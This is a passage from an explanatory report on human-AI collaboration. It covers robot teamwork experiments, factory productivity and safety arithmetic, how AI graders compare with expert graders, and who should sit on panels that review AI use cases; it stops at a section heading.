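Chaski's robot had a complete plan from the start, but in many jobs the robot first has to learn how its partner likes to work. Usually the person teaches it by rewarding good actions and penalising bad ones. Shah and colleagues tried an alternative called cross-training, in which team members swap roles for a while. *New Technology Lets People, Robots Work Together* (Weber, 2014) describes the experiment, which had 36 participants.

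Each person first trained with a robot in a virtual environment. In half the teams, the person trained the robot by giving it rewards. In the other half, the person and the robot switched roles halfway through, so that the robot could watch the person do its job. All the teams then did the task with a real robot, in their original roles. In the teams that had switched roles, the person and the robot spent 71% more time moving simultaneously than in the teams that had used rewards, and the person spent 41% less time idle. People in the teams that had switched roles also trusted the robot more.

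More simultaneous work should make a job shorter, but by less than the percentage suggests. If someone is always moving, the total time is

T = P + R − O

where P is the person's working time, R is the robot's and O is the time they overlap. Suppose each has 60 seconds of work. With an overlap of 20 seconds, the job takes 100 seconds. Raising the overlap by 71%, to about 34 seconds, reduces the total to 86 seconds, a saving of 14%. There would be no saving if the robot simply moved about more without getting more done. MIT Technology Review described this kind of role-swapping as getting the job done more quickly, but overlap and idle time are indirect evidence of that.

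Shah thinks the improvement comes from the person adapting, because swapping roles teaches people what the robot is likely to do, while rewards pass information only from the person to the robot. This explanation is plausible, but the robots in the two groups also learned by different methods, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the person adapting and how much from the robot's training.

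### Who should assign the tasks?

People and robots could also lose time because someone divides the work badly. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, tested whether a person or the robot should divide it. Twenty-four people recruited around a university campus each led a team with a robot and an experimenter who acted as their assistant. Each team had to fetch, check and build eight kits of Lego parts. Only two team members could use the fetching stations at once, and the team had to finish building each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

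Each participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order: the robot assigned every task, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest, or the participant assigned everything. In all three, the robot's software decided the order of the tasks. When the software also assigned them, it looked for a balanced division of work, checked whether it could put the tasks in a workable order, and kept the best schedule from 25 attempts.

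| Who assigns the tasks | Planning (seconds) | Assembly (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |
| Participant and robot | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |

Assembly was about 11% faster with the robot's plan than with the participant's. With planning time included, the job took 39% less time, and four-fifths of that saving came from not waiting for a person to plan on paper. The participants had never done this before and each planned the whole team's work only once, so they would probably have become quicker at planning with practice. Assembly did get faster with practice. The third attempt took 66 seconds less than the first, about the same as the difference between the best and worst arrangements.

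Most people preferred to let the robot assign everything, although Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to prefer partial control. They were also more willing to work with the robot again on those terms. Some disagreed strongly, and one wrote that there is "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Idle time was not clearly related to which arrangement people preferred, so managers shouldn't assume that workers will be happier just because they wait less.

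A second experiment, also with 24 participants, replaced the robot with a human co-leader. For a fair comparison, the co-leader worked at the robot's slow pace and secretly used the same scheduling software. People felt that the human co-leader appreciated and understood them better than the robot did. When participants chose their own tasks, those working with the robot took on about 12% more work than the software would have given them, while those working with a person took on about 11% less. However, putting the robot in charge of assigning tasks raised people's opinion of it more than putting the human co-leader in charge raised their opinion of that person.

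By contrast, *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (MHL News, 2024) reports on a warehouse experiment in which workers picked items from shelves with collaborative robots. Productivity was 8.3% higher when the person led and the robot followed than when the robot was in charge. The researchers, writing in Harvard Business Review, attributed this to people being more motivated when they have some autonomy. The MHL News article doesn't give the number of workers or the length of the experiment, so it is hard to judge how reliable the figure is.

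The two results may be compatible. Software is good at calculations such as dividing 16 subtasks among three workers under several time limits. Walking through a warehouse involves few hard calculations, so how being led by a machine affects a person's effort may matter more there. Gombolay and colleagues' participants also worked for only about 15 minutes under each arrangement, and people would probably enjoy following a robot's orders less over a year.

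Workers may also know things the software doesn't, for example that a colleague has a sore shoulder or that one rack is hard to reach. Gombolay and colleagues cite earlier research in which veteran operators sometimes produced better plans than optimisation software. Several of their participants suggested letting the robot assign tasks but allowing people to override it if they were bored or overwhelmed. This arrangement seems the best default for a factory, since it keeps most of the saving in planning time. But it combines findings from two separate experiments, and neither experiment tested the combination.

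### Mixed teams against people or robots alone

To support a claim like the one about BMW, an experiment has to measure people alone, robots alone and the two together, as the studies in the 2024 human-AI meta-analysis did. The University of Göttingen's *Better together* (2019) describes such an experiment by Matthias Klumpp and colleagues from three German universities. In a simulation of a factory's material supply, they timed a team of human drivers, a team of robots and a mixed team on transport tasks with vehicles. The mixed team was the most efficient and had the fewest accidents.

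The mixed team was both faster and safer than people or robots alone, which surprised the researchers because people often assume that full automation is the most efficient. But the press release gives no times, accident counts or team sizes, so the time saved could be a few seconds or several minutes. It also doesn't identify what the mixed team did better. Perhaps the robots kept to predictable routes while the people dealt with blockages. If so, the advantage would shrink in a warehouse where nothing blocks the way, or as robots learned to go around obstacles.

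Klumpp concluded from the results that excessive fears of dramatic job losses are unjustified. The simulation only weakly supports this, because a mixed team can be the fastest and still employ far fewer people than an all-human one. Robots have also changed since 2019, so the best mix may now include a larger share of them.

### Accuracy, rework and quality

A faster team can produce less if it makes more mistakes. Let t be the time to make one piece, d the share of pieces with a defect and r the average time to put a defect right. The time per good piece is then

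t + d × r

Suppose a worker alone takes 3 minutes per piece, 2% of the pieces are defective, and each defect takes 10 minutes to fix. Including repairs, that averages 3.2 minutes per good piece. With a robot's help the worker takes 2.7 minutes, 10% less, but 6% of the pieces are defective. The average rises to 3.3 minutes, so the robot slows the job down. It would save time only if the defect rate stayed below 5%. Timing only the assembly would not show this, and the problem would be especially easy to overlook if another department did the repairs.

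None of the laboratory experiments on assembly provides the numbers for this calculation. Shah and colleagues timed the building of the block structures and measured waiting. Gombolay and colleagues told participants to avoid mistakes, but their objective measures covered only planning, assembly and idle time. Checking each Lego kit was part of the job in their experiment, but the robot only simulated its check, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether robots are good inspectors.

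Some weak evidence comes from BMW's factory in Spartanburg, which introduced collaborative robots to its door assembly line in 2013. According to a BMW press release by Schillmoeller, workers put a protective foil on the inside of the door and press it on lightly. Four robots then fix it firmly in place, which workers used to do with a hand roller. Daugherty and Wilson write that the rolling had strained workers' wrists, and that people seemed less consistent at it than at other tasks. This is a sensible way to divide the work, because machines can apply steady pressure more easily and people can handle loose foil more easily. But Daugherty and Wilson don't give a count of badly sealed doors before and after the change, which they would need to support the claim about inconsistency.

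The measures were clearer in a more recent BMW trial. In 2025 the same factory used a humanoid robot from the company Figure AI to load sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three targets:

- finish each cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading
- load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift
- need no human to pause or reset the robot during a shift.

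These figures are targets rather than results, but they show what a factory should measure, because a robot could meet any one of them and miss the others. The accuracy target is also less strict than it sounds. A ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot with 99% accuracy would still load parts wrongly about four times a shift. Unless another machine catches those errors, someone would have to deal with them, which is hard to reconcile with a target of no interventions.

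Assembly Magazine reports that the robots ran for 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. At three parts a cycle, that is about 30,000 cycles, or an average of one every 150 seconds. The robots may still have met the 84-second target in each cycle and spent the rest of the time waiting for the production line. BMW Group states that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months, but it loaded only about three pieces of metal per car. The trial also provides little evidence about teamwork, because the robot did a worker's job and passed its parts to other robots.

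Robots tend to make different kinds of mistakes from people. A tired worker may misplace a part now and then. If someone knocks a fixture out of position at the start of a shift, a robot that repeats its movement exactly could misplace every part until somebody notices, perhaps hundreds of cycles later. A worker would probably notice sooner. To plan quality checks, a factory therefore needs to know both the average defect rate and whether defects come singly or in long runs, since checking every fiftieth piece would usually catch a long run but miss most single faults.

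### How safety rules limit speed

A robot that works near people can't always move at full speed. MIT Technology Review noted that BMW's door robots were relatively slow and light, which made them safer to be around. Conventional industrial robots could have done the same work much faster, but they were dangerous to stand next to and hard to fit into a line of human workers.

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision replaced the 2011 edition and added guidance on shared workspaces from a separate document. It refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots because safety depends on the whole job, including whether the robot is holding something dangerous, such as a knife.

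One approach is to limit how hard the robot can hit or squeeze someone. The acceptable force depends on the part of the body, and is lower for the face than for the thigh. The energy of a moving arm is ½mv², where m is the moving mass and v its speed, so halving the speed reduces the energy to a quarter. A designer can also make the arm lighter or cover it with padding, but a heavy load in its grip still adds to the moving mass.

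The other main approach is to let the robot move fast but make it slow down or stop before a person can reach it. The distance it needs is roughly

(person's speed × time until the robot stops) + distance the robot travels in that time + a safety margin

Suppose a worker walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves towards the worker at 1 metre a second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake. In that time the worker covers 0.8 metres and the robot 0.3, so they must start at least 1.1 metres apart, plus a safety margin. If the robot moves twice as fast and brakes equally hard, the distance grows to about 2.4 metres. In a cramped workshop, a faster robot might therefore have to stop more often and get less done.

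This trade-off affects any claim about productivity. If a worker is close to the robot 40% of the time, and the robot then runs at a quarter of its normal speed, its average speed falls by 30%. A supplier's demonstration with nobody nearby would not show that loss. The factory can reduce it by arranging the work so that the person and the robot need the same spot less often, although they will then appear to work together less closely.

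Short trials are of little use for measuring injury rates. Even if nobody had been hurt in 1,250 hours of work, a standard statistical rule would put the upper limit at 3 injuries per 1,250 hours, or one every 417 hours. For 100 full-time workers, that is about 480 injuries a year. To rule out a rate above three a year for those workers, the factory would need about 200,000 hours without an injury. Until such records exist, a robot's safety has to be judged by its speed, force and stopping distance, which engineers can measure directly. Gains such as less wrist strain also appear slowly, so measuring them takes several years of health records.

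### What carries over to reviewing AI decisions

The speed figures from these studies don't apply to reviewing AI decisions. Nexi fetched blocks and the person put them together, so neither had to judge the other's work. If Nexi had brought the wrong bag, the participant would have seen the wrong blocks, whereas a wrong recommendation to refuse a claim can look exactly like a right one. None of the robot experiments tested automation bias or measured a catch rate, so they aren't evidence that a person will correct an AI's mistakes.

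Reducing idle time could help the insurer's assessors too. If each of the 2,000 weekly files took 20 seconds to load its photographs, assessors would spend about 11 hours a week waiting. Software that loaded the next file in advance would save that time without influencing any decision. But reporting a 95% fall in waiting would repeat the mistake in the BMW claim, because the saving is less than 7% of the 167 hours that a full review takes. Accuracy could improve only if assessors spent the saved time on difficult claims.

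Letting software assign the work may also carry over, since choosing which assessor gets which file is a scheduling problem like the one with the Lego kits. Assessors could keep the right to swap files, for instance when they know a customer. A rough equivalent of role-swapping is to have assessors decide some claims without the AI. It is unclear whether that would help them notice the AI's errors, because people in the cross-training experiment learned to predict a robot's movements, not to find fault with its answers.

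Anticipation is the feature most likely to do harm if an insurer copies it. Chaski's robot helped by bringing the next bag before the person asked. But an AI that shows its recommendation before the assessor has opened the file may anchor the assessor's judgement. The insurer could have the AI fetch the policy, the photographs and the weather data early and show its recommendation later.

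## Are human experts still needed to grade AI systems?

Organisations still need experts to decide what counts as good work and to check the graders, but they no longer need experts to mark most answers. On some tests, an AI grader (an AI model that scores other systems' output) agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. Experts disagree a lot, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

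### How blind expert grading works

OpenAI's GDPval test compares AI systems' work with that of professionals (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The researchers picked 44 mostly digital occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy, then recruited people with at least four years' experience (14 on average) to write 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Reviewers checked each task at least three times. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. The test leaves out work that depends on conversation, private data or a company's own software, so its scores are a poor guide to those parts of a job.

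Graders also need a scoring guide. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, physicians wrote the criteria, and a grader marks each one as met or not met. GDPval's graders instead rank two or more pieces of work on the same task and explain their choice in writing. They used detailed rubrics, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). A list of criteria makes marks easier to check but can miss a serious fault. One legal test therefore gives no credit to work that meets every criterion but contains a material fabrication, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page.

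The graders worked in the occupation the task came from and weren't told who or what had produced each piece. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok's output sometimes included its own name, so some graders could probably recognize AI work. A simple test of blinding is to ask graders afterwards which pieces they think an AI made.

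For the main results, each model attempted 220 of the tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which at more than an hour each would take one person about a year of full-time work.

GDPval averages the grades when graders disagree. This is enough for an overall score, but an insurer that needs one reference answer per claim could have a third assessor settle disagreements between the first two. Those two should record their marks before they discuss the claim, or the junior one may just defer to the senior one. If the policy allows two answers, the insurer should record both.

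### How often experts agree

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each comparison as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the gap between their scores. Agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and OpenAI's experimental AI grader.

Some of that agreement is luck. Suppose two assessors mark 100 AI answers, each passes 80 of them, and they agree on 85. If they had marked at random at those rates, both would pass 64% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far they get from chance towards perfect agreement:

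κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If each assessor had passed only half the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85 agreements would give a kappa of 0.70.

Patwardhan and colleagues didn't use kappa, because their scores include ties, but a rough estimate is possible. If ties were rare and each side won half the time, the experts' kappa would be about 0.42 and the AI grader's about 0.31, which makes the five-point gap look larger. Chance also helps to explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time, and two graders who each picked it at random that often would agree on 78% of pairs.

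### Are the experts right?

When experts agree only 71% of the time, a single expert's grade can't be assumed correct. If every comparison had a right answer and experts' mistakes were independent, 71% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three about 92% of the time. A perfect AI grader would then agree with a single expert on only about 82% of comparisons, so an organisation shouldn't treat every disagreement with an expert as the AI's mistake.

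Real experts may share the same blind spots, and some questions of style have no right answer. When other experts re-rated work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's work ahead.

Physicians also disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, and their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is a little under 0.4. The paper also cites research in which pathologists matched the reference diagnosis on only 48% of borderline breast biopsies, and trials in which the kappa for diagnosing major depression was 0.28.

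Dropping the harshest and most lenient graders would barely reduce disagreement. Differences in physicians' general strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench marks, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Most of the variation came from individual cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Clearer questions should therefore reduce disagreement, although these categories explained only about 3% of the variation.

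### What AI graders save

A GDPval expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a task for the first time, at an estimated cost of $86. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five general AI models from 2026, which took three to six seconds per verdict and cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand verdicts. The models compared short texts, while GDPval's experts opened spreadsheets and slides, but the difference is still enormous.

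When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same everyday questions twice, these models repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts. They also tested typed decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The typed models typically cost about a thirty-seventh as much, and six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts.

The time experts spend checking AI work also limits how much they save by using it. A GDPval task takes a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an AI attempt takes 109. A professional who reviews one attempt and redoes the job if it falls short therefore saves time only if more than about 27% of attempts are good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would slow professionals down, while GPT-5, with repeated attempts, would make the work 1.63 times cheaper. That is a saving of 39%, not the 60% given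 in One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*.

### Known faults of AI graders

To measure bias, Lukassen and colleagues gave AI graders pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They then changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they just asked the same question again.

| Fault | Evidence |
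|---|---|
| Favouring an answer for its position | At most 6 extra changes per 100 verdicts in the 2026 general models, against 37 and 21 in two older ones; up to 24 in typed decision models |
| Reacting to length | GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding; all five 2026 general models punished it, even when the padded answer was better |
| Reacting to tone | An emotional rewrite of the better answer cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%; general models were also strongly affected |
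| Distrusting citations | An invented citation on the better answer cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 66% to 41% |

Some of these reactions may be reasonable, since padding can make an answer worse, the citations were fake, and an emotional rewrite may be less clear. But a grader that reacts this way could mark down a correct letter to a bereaved customer because of its tone.

AI graders' well-known preference for long answers depends on the model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the graders it tested preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models grading answers about images were even more sensitive to length than to order. Test makers can correct for length in the score. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a length-adjusted result for HealthBench Professional, a newer version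 of the medical test.

AI graders may also favour their own output, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because a model's own answers may really be better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. GDPval's grader, which was built on GPT-5, matched experts less well on work by OpenAI's stronger models. In *Judging the Judges*, however, graders didn't consistently prefer output from their own model family. The safest choice is a grader from a different company than the system being tested.

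Adding more AI graders is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the typed decision models and the 2026 general models tended to change their verdicts on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups, so three AI graders that agree may all have reacted to the same irrelevant detail. Asking each grader twice, with the answers in opposite orders, cancels out a preference for position but doubles the number of gradings.

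### Physicians and AI graders on HealthBench

*MeditronFO* (2026) used an open model, Gemma-4-31B, to grade whether answers met the criteria in 29,511 HealthBench cases that two to five physicians had also graded. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met"), was 0.698 between the model and the physicians and 0.672 among the physicians themselves.

The AI grader matched a typical physician slightly better than another physician did. It could do this without better medical judgement, because a grader that reliably gives the most common opinion will agree with individual physicians more often than they agree with each other. Such a grader will also repeat any mistake that most physicians make.

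Changing the grader can also change the results. *MeditronFO* compared its grades for one model with OpenAI's published grades and found that the gap varied by type of criterion, so no single correction could remove it. A hospital that compares two medical systems should therefore use the same grader for both.

### When the system is better than the expert

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in 2024 doctors could improve a model's answers by editing them, but that by April 2025 newer models outscored physicians without help. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) gave physicians HealthBench Professional tasks matched to their specialty, with web access and no time limit, and the best AI system still scored higher.

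Experts can often recognise a bad answer even when they couldn't write the best one. Their judgement becomes unreliable when a correct answer looks wrong to them. Experts are then more useful for writing grading criteria, looking for dangerous failures and checking predictions against what later happened. In about a third of the examples in HealthBench Professional, physicians deliberately tried to make models fail.

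GDPval originally compared AI systems' work with that of human professionals. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professionals' work 84.9% of the time, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. By July, OpenAI was instead listing results from Artificial Analysis' version, which compares AI systems with each other and turns the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, but the next two models were within ten points and the margin of error was 26.

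The scale gives the AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1600 points. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 266 points means winning about 82% of comparisons with that model. This helps a buyer choose between systems, but it doesn't show whether any of them is good enough to use. Someone who knows the work has to decide that. A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. When experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, they called about 3% of it catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud.

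### When a machine can check the result

In mathematics, a program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it said an internal version of the model had helped find a proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before some kind of order has to appear. Lean later verified the proof, so no expert needs to search it for a faulty step.

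An expert still has to judge whether the formal statement proved in Lean is the one people wanted to prove. For example, Lean's standard subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a statement containing n − 5 may mean something unintended when n is less than 5. If someone adds an assumption that can never hold, any conclusion follows from it, even a nonsensical one, and Lean will accept the proof. Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes much less time than checking a long proof, but it requires someone who understands the original problem.

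Automated checks are usually less complete outside mathematics. A program can confirm that an insurer's payment equals the damage minus the excess, but not that the AI chose the right clause of the policy. The checks may also need correcting. Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of computer work that Artificial Analysis lists, has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 and differs only in the programs that score them.

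### Experts set the standard and audit a sample

The evidence favours having experts write the scoring guide and mark a sample, while an AI grader marks everything. Patwardhan and colleagues recommended expert grading over their own AI grader, and excluded 12 of 220 tasks because it couldn't grade them reliably. Newer graders are probably better, but an organisation can only find out how well one works on its own tasks by comparing its marks with those of experts.

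Suppose the insurer tests a new claims AI on 5,000 old claims. Two senior assessors separately mark the AI's recommendations on 400 randomly chosen claims, without seeing the AI grader's marks, which could cause automation bias. A third assessor settles disagreements. At five minutes a mark, the first two assessors together need about 67 hours, compared with 833 hours to mark all 5,000 claims.

The AI grader passes 92% of the 5,000 recommendations. In the sample of 400, it passes 24 that the assessors fail and fails 8 that they pass, so it overstates the pass rate by 16 in 400, or 4 percentage points. The insurer's best estimate of the pass rate is therefore 88%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

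The assessors' 400 marks alone would give a margin of about 3.1 points, so the AI grader adds little precision to the overall score. It is more useful for finding groups of claims that the claims AI handles badly, and for testing each new version of the claims AI within hours. The assessors can then check those groups closely, since the grader may be too generous on storm claims and too strict on theft claims.

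The insurer could also send its assessors the verdicts the grader is unsure about. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts that typed decision models gave with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. Emotional tone and citations reversed even confident verdicts, so the insurer still needs the random sample. It should draw a new one whenever it changes the AI grader or the claims AI, because the 4-point correction may no longer hold.

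## Who should sit on the panel that reviews an AI use case?

A review panel needs members who can answer every question that could change its decision, including someone who can stop the project. At the insurer, that means six permanent members and three specialists who attend when a case needs them. Official guidance supports mixing disciplines and using assessors who didn't build the system. The evidence that such panels make better decisions is mostly indirect.

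### The questions and the seats

Suppose the insurer is considering the AI that recommends whether to pay home claims. A panel of managers and software engineers could establish that it is fast and affordable, but might not ask whether customers would understand a refusal. The table lists the questions the panel needs to ask and the seat responsible for each.

| Seat | Question | At the insurer | Attendance |
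|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | What is a right decision, and which mistakes are worst? | Senior claims assessor | Permanent |
| Front-line user | Could I disagree with the AI on a busy day? | Assessor who would use it | Permanent seat, new person for each use case |
| Voice for those affected | Who could lose out, and would they know? | Adviser from a consumer group | Permanent |
| Evaluator | Would our tests reveal a harm? | Statistician from outside the claims department | Permanent |
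| Legal and privacy | Is this lawful, and what can customers demand? | Company lawyer with privacy training | Permanent |
| Owner | Is it worth the risk, and when do we stop? | Head of home claims | Permanent |
| Engineer | What information does the AI use, and how does it fail? | Engineer from the supplier | Called in for each system |
| Security | How could someone trick it or steal data? | Security engineer | Called in for new systems and new access rights |
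| Human factors | What will people really do with its advice? | Specialist in how people use machines | Called in before launch and after major changes |

The practitioner and the front-line user may both be assessors, but they know different things. A senior assessor knows that wrongly refusing a claim after a house fire does far more harm than overpaying for a carpet. An assessor who clears 60 files a day knows that an override takes ten minutes and that staff are too busy on Fridays to spend that long on one.

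The consumer adviser's seat is probably the hardest to fill. One person can't represent every policyholder, and after years on the panel the adviser may start to think like the insurer, which a fixed term would help prevent. Staff rarely hear from customers who gave up without complaining, so they may overestimate how well they can speak for customers themselves.

The supplier's engineer should answer questions and leave before the panel decides. Nobody else can explain what the AI does when an invoice is missing, but the engineer has an interest in the sale. The head of home claims also has an interest in approval, because the savings go into that department's budget. The owner has to be there to answer for the results, but another member, such as the lawyer, should chair the meetings and be able to take a dispute to the company's board.

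A smaller insurer could combine some seats. One assessor could be both practitioner and user, and a statistician with the right training could also cover human factors. The person who built the system shouldn't also evaluate it.

### What NIST and ISO recommend

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends that a "diverse team" inform decisions about risk throughout a system's life. The team could be diverse in, for example, demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds.

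For regular assessments, NIST recommends independent assessors, "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers for the system", or both. It also recommends consulting users, outside experts and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Under that wording, an organisation that tolerates a lot of risk could decide to consult nobody.

The wording on diversity may change. The White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice attached to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and a revision is in progress. The insurer would still need both an assessor and a statistician on its panel, regardless of the new wording.

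ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is less specific. NIST has matched its own framework to the standard's headings, which include roles, responsibilities and authorities (5.3), competence (7.2), and AI roles (B.3.2). An organisation can assign roles and check competence without a mixed panel, so a buyer can't infer from a supplier's ISO certificate that a practitioner or customer had any say in a particular use case.

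### Canada's review by level of impact

Canada's federal government requires more review for systems that could do more harm. Under its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department first completes a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. The table is based on the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Outside review | Who may decide | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
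| 1: little or no impact | None | AI alone | None |
| 2: moderate | At least one expert | AI alone | None |
| 3: high | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Head of the department |
| 4: very high | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The last column may be out of date, because the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes a June 2025 amendment that strengthened senior-level accountability.

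The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* normally requires reviewers to have at least five years' relevant work experience. It strongly recommends more than one reviewer at every level that requires review, because the review should cover both technical fields, such as statistics, and ethical ones, such as privacy or public policy. It also recommends consulting people from affected groups where possible.

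Reviewers start by checking the questionnaire. If an answer looks wrong, they should pause until the department has dealt with it, because a system assigned the wrong level would get the wrong safeguards. They then examine the data, fairness, privacy, security and the model, and divide their findings into major and minor issues. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. The department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason, but it must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live.

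### US federal boards

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets AI rules for most US federal agencies. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) gave large agencies 90 days from April 2025 to convene an AI governance board. The agency's second-in-command chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. The board must include the offices responsible for IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

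This memo requires customer experience staff, programme evaluators and the officials who implement AI in a programme to be on the panel only "when relevant". Gilbert + Tobin's *New US benchmark for government AI* shows that the 2024 rules, which the memo replaced, included them on the basic list, along with a representative for equity. Neither version requires a front-line user or a member of the public on the panel, although agencies must give both groups a way to provide feedback where appropriate.

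The board also doesn't have to examine each use case. OMB requires a written impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, which is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as rights, health or access to insurance. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and their comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. One reviewer is enough, so a use case could go ahead without a practitioner, a statistician and a lawyer discussing it together. Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* describes a companion memo that does require a mixed team for planned AI purchases, with legal, IT, procurement, privacy, civil liberties and operational staff assessing each one.

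Some agencies have struggled to fill the seats. In September 2026, nearly 15 months after the deadline, the Small Business Administration's inspector general said that the agency needed a governance board (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). By February 2026, the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department had 378 AI use cases that month, or 126 for each person in post. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office, recommends that the Pentagon define roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the forum where officials discuss these issues.

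### Two hospital panels

Hospitals have some of the best-documented panels. Duke Health's Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight committee draws on clinicians, data scientists and staff who deal with IT, regulation and hospital operations. It has been adding AI models to its portfolio since January 2021. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues from Duke described the committee in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (2022).

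A team that wants to use a model registers it, and the committee must approve each move to a new stage. Silent evaluation follows development. The model runs on current patients' data but clinicians don't see its output, so the team can count the model's errors without affecting anyone's care. The next stage is effectiveness evaluation, in which clinicians use the model on a limited scale while the team measures whether it helps. General use comes last, with continued monitoring.

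In 2022 the committee was managing 52 models, so the process can handle a large portfolio. The number doesn't measure how strict the process is, since a panel that approved everything would also have a long list. In a 2024 guide, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues set out criteria under five headings: clinical value and safety, fairness and equity, usability and adoption, transparency and accountability, and regulatory compliance.

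The insurer could run its claims AI for a month without acting on its output. The panel could then examine real cases where the AI and the claims staff disagreed, before any customer is refused at the AI's suggestion.

At Stanford Health Care, the data science team assesses whether a proposed model is fair, useful and reliable. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Standing on FURM Ground*. An ethical review looks for conflicts between the values of the people involved. The team then simulates how useful the model would be, projects its finances, checks that the hospital's IT can support it, and plans how to introduce and monitor it.

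The simulation covers more than the model's accuracy, because the benefit also depends on what staff do with the output and whether they have time to do it. If an AI correctly picked out 300 claims a week that needed a phone call, but the insurer's staff could make only 100 calls, the other 200 customers would get no benefit.

Callahan and colleagues report six assessments, some covering tools that could affect tens of thousands of patients a year. Two had moved on to planning and implementation. The other four had not, which suggests that a favourable outcome wasn't automatic, although projects also stall for lack of money or staff. Both accounts come from the institutions that run the reviews, and neither compares patients' outcomes with those at a hospital without such a process.

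### When a majority beats one person

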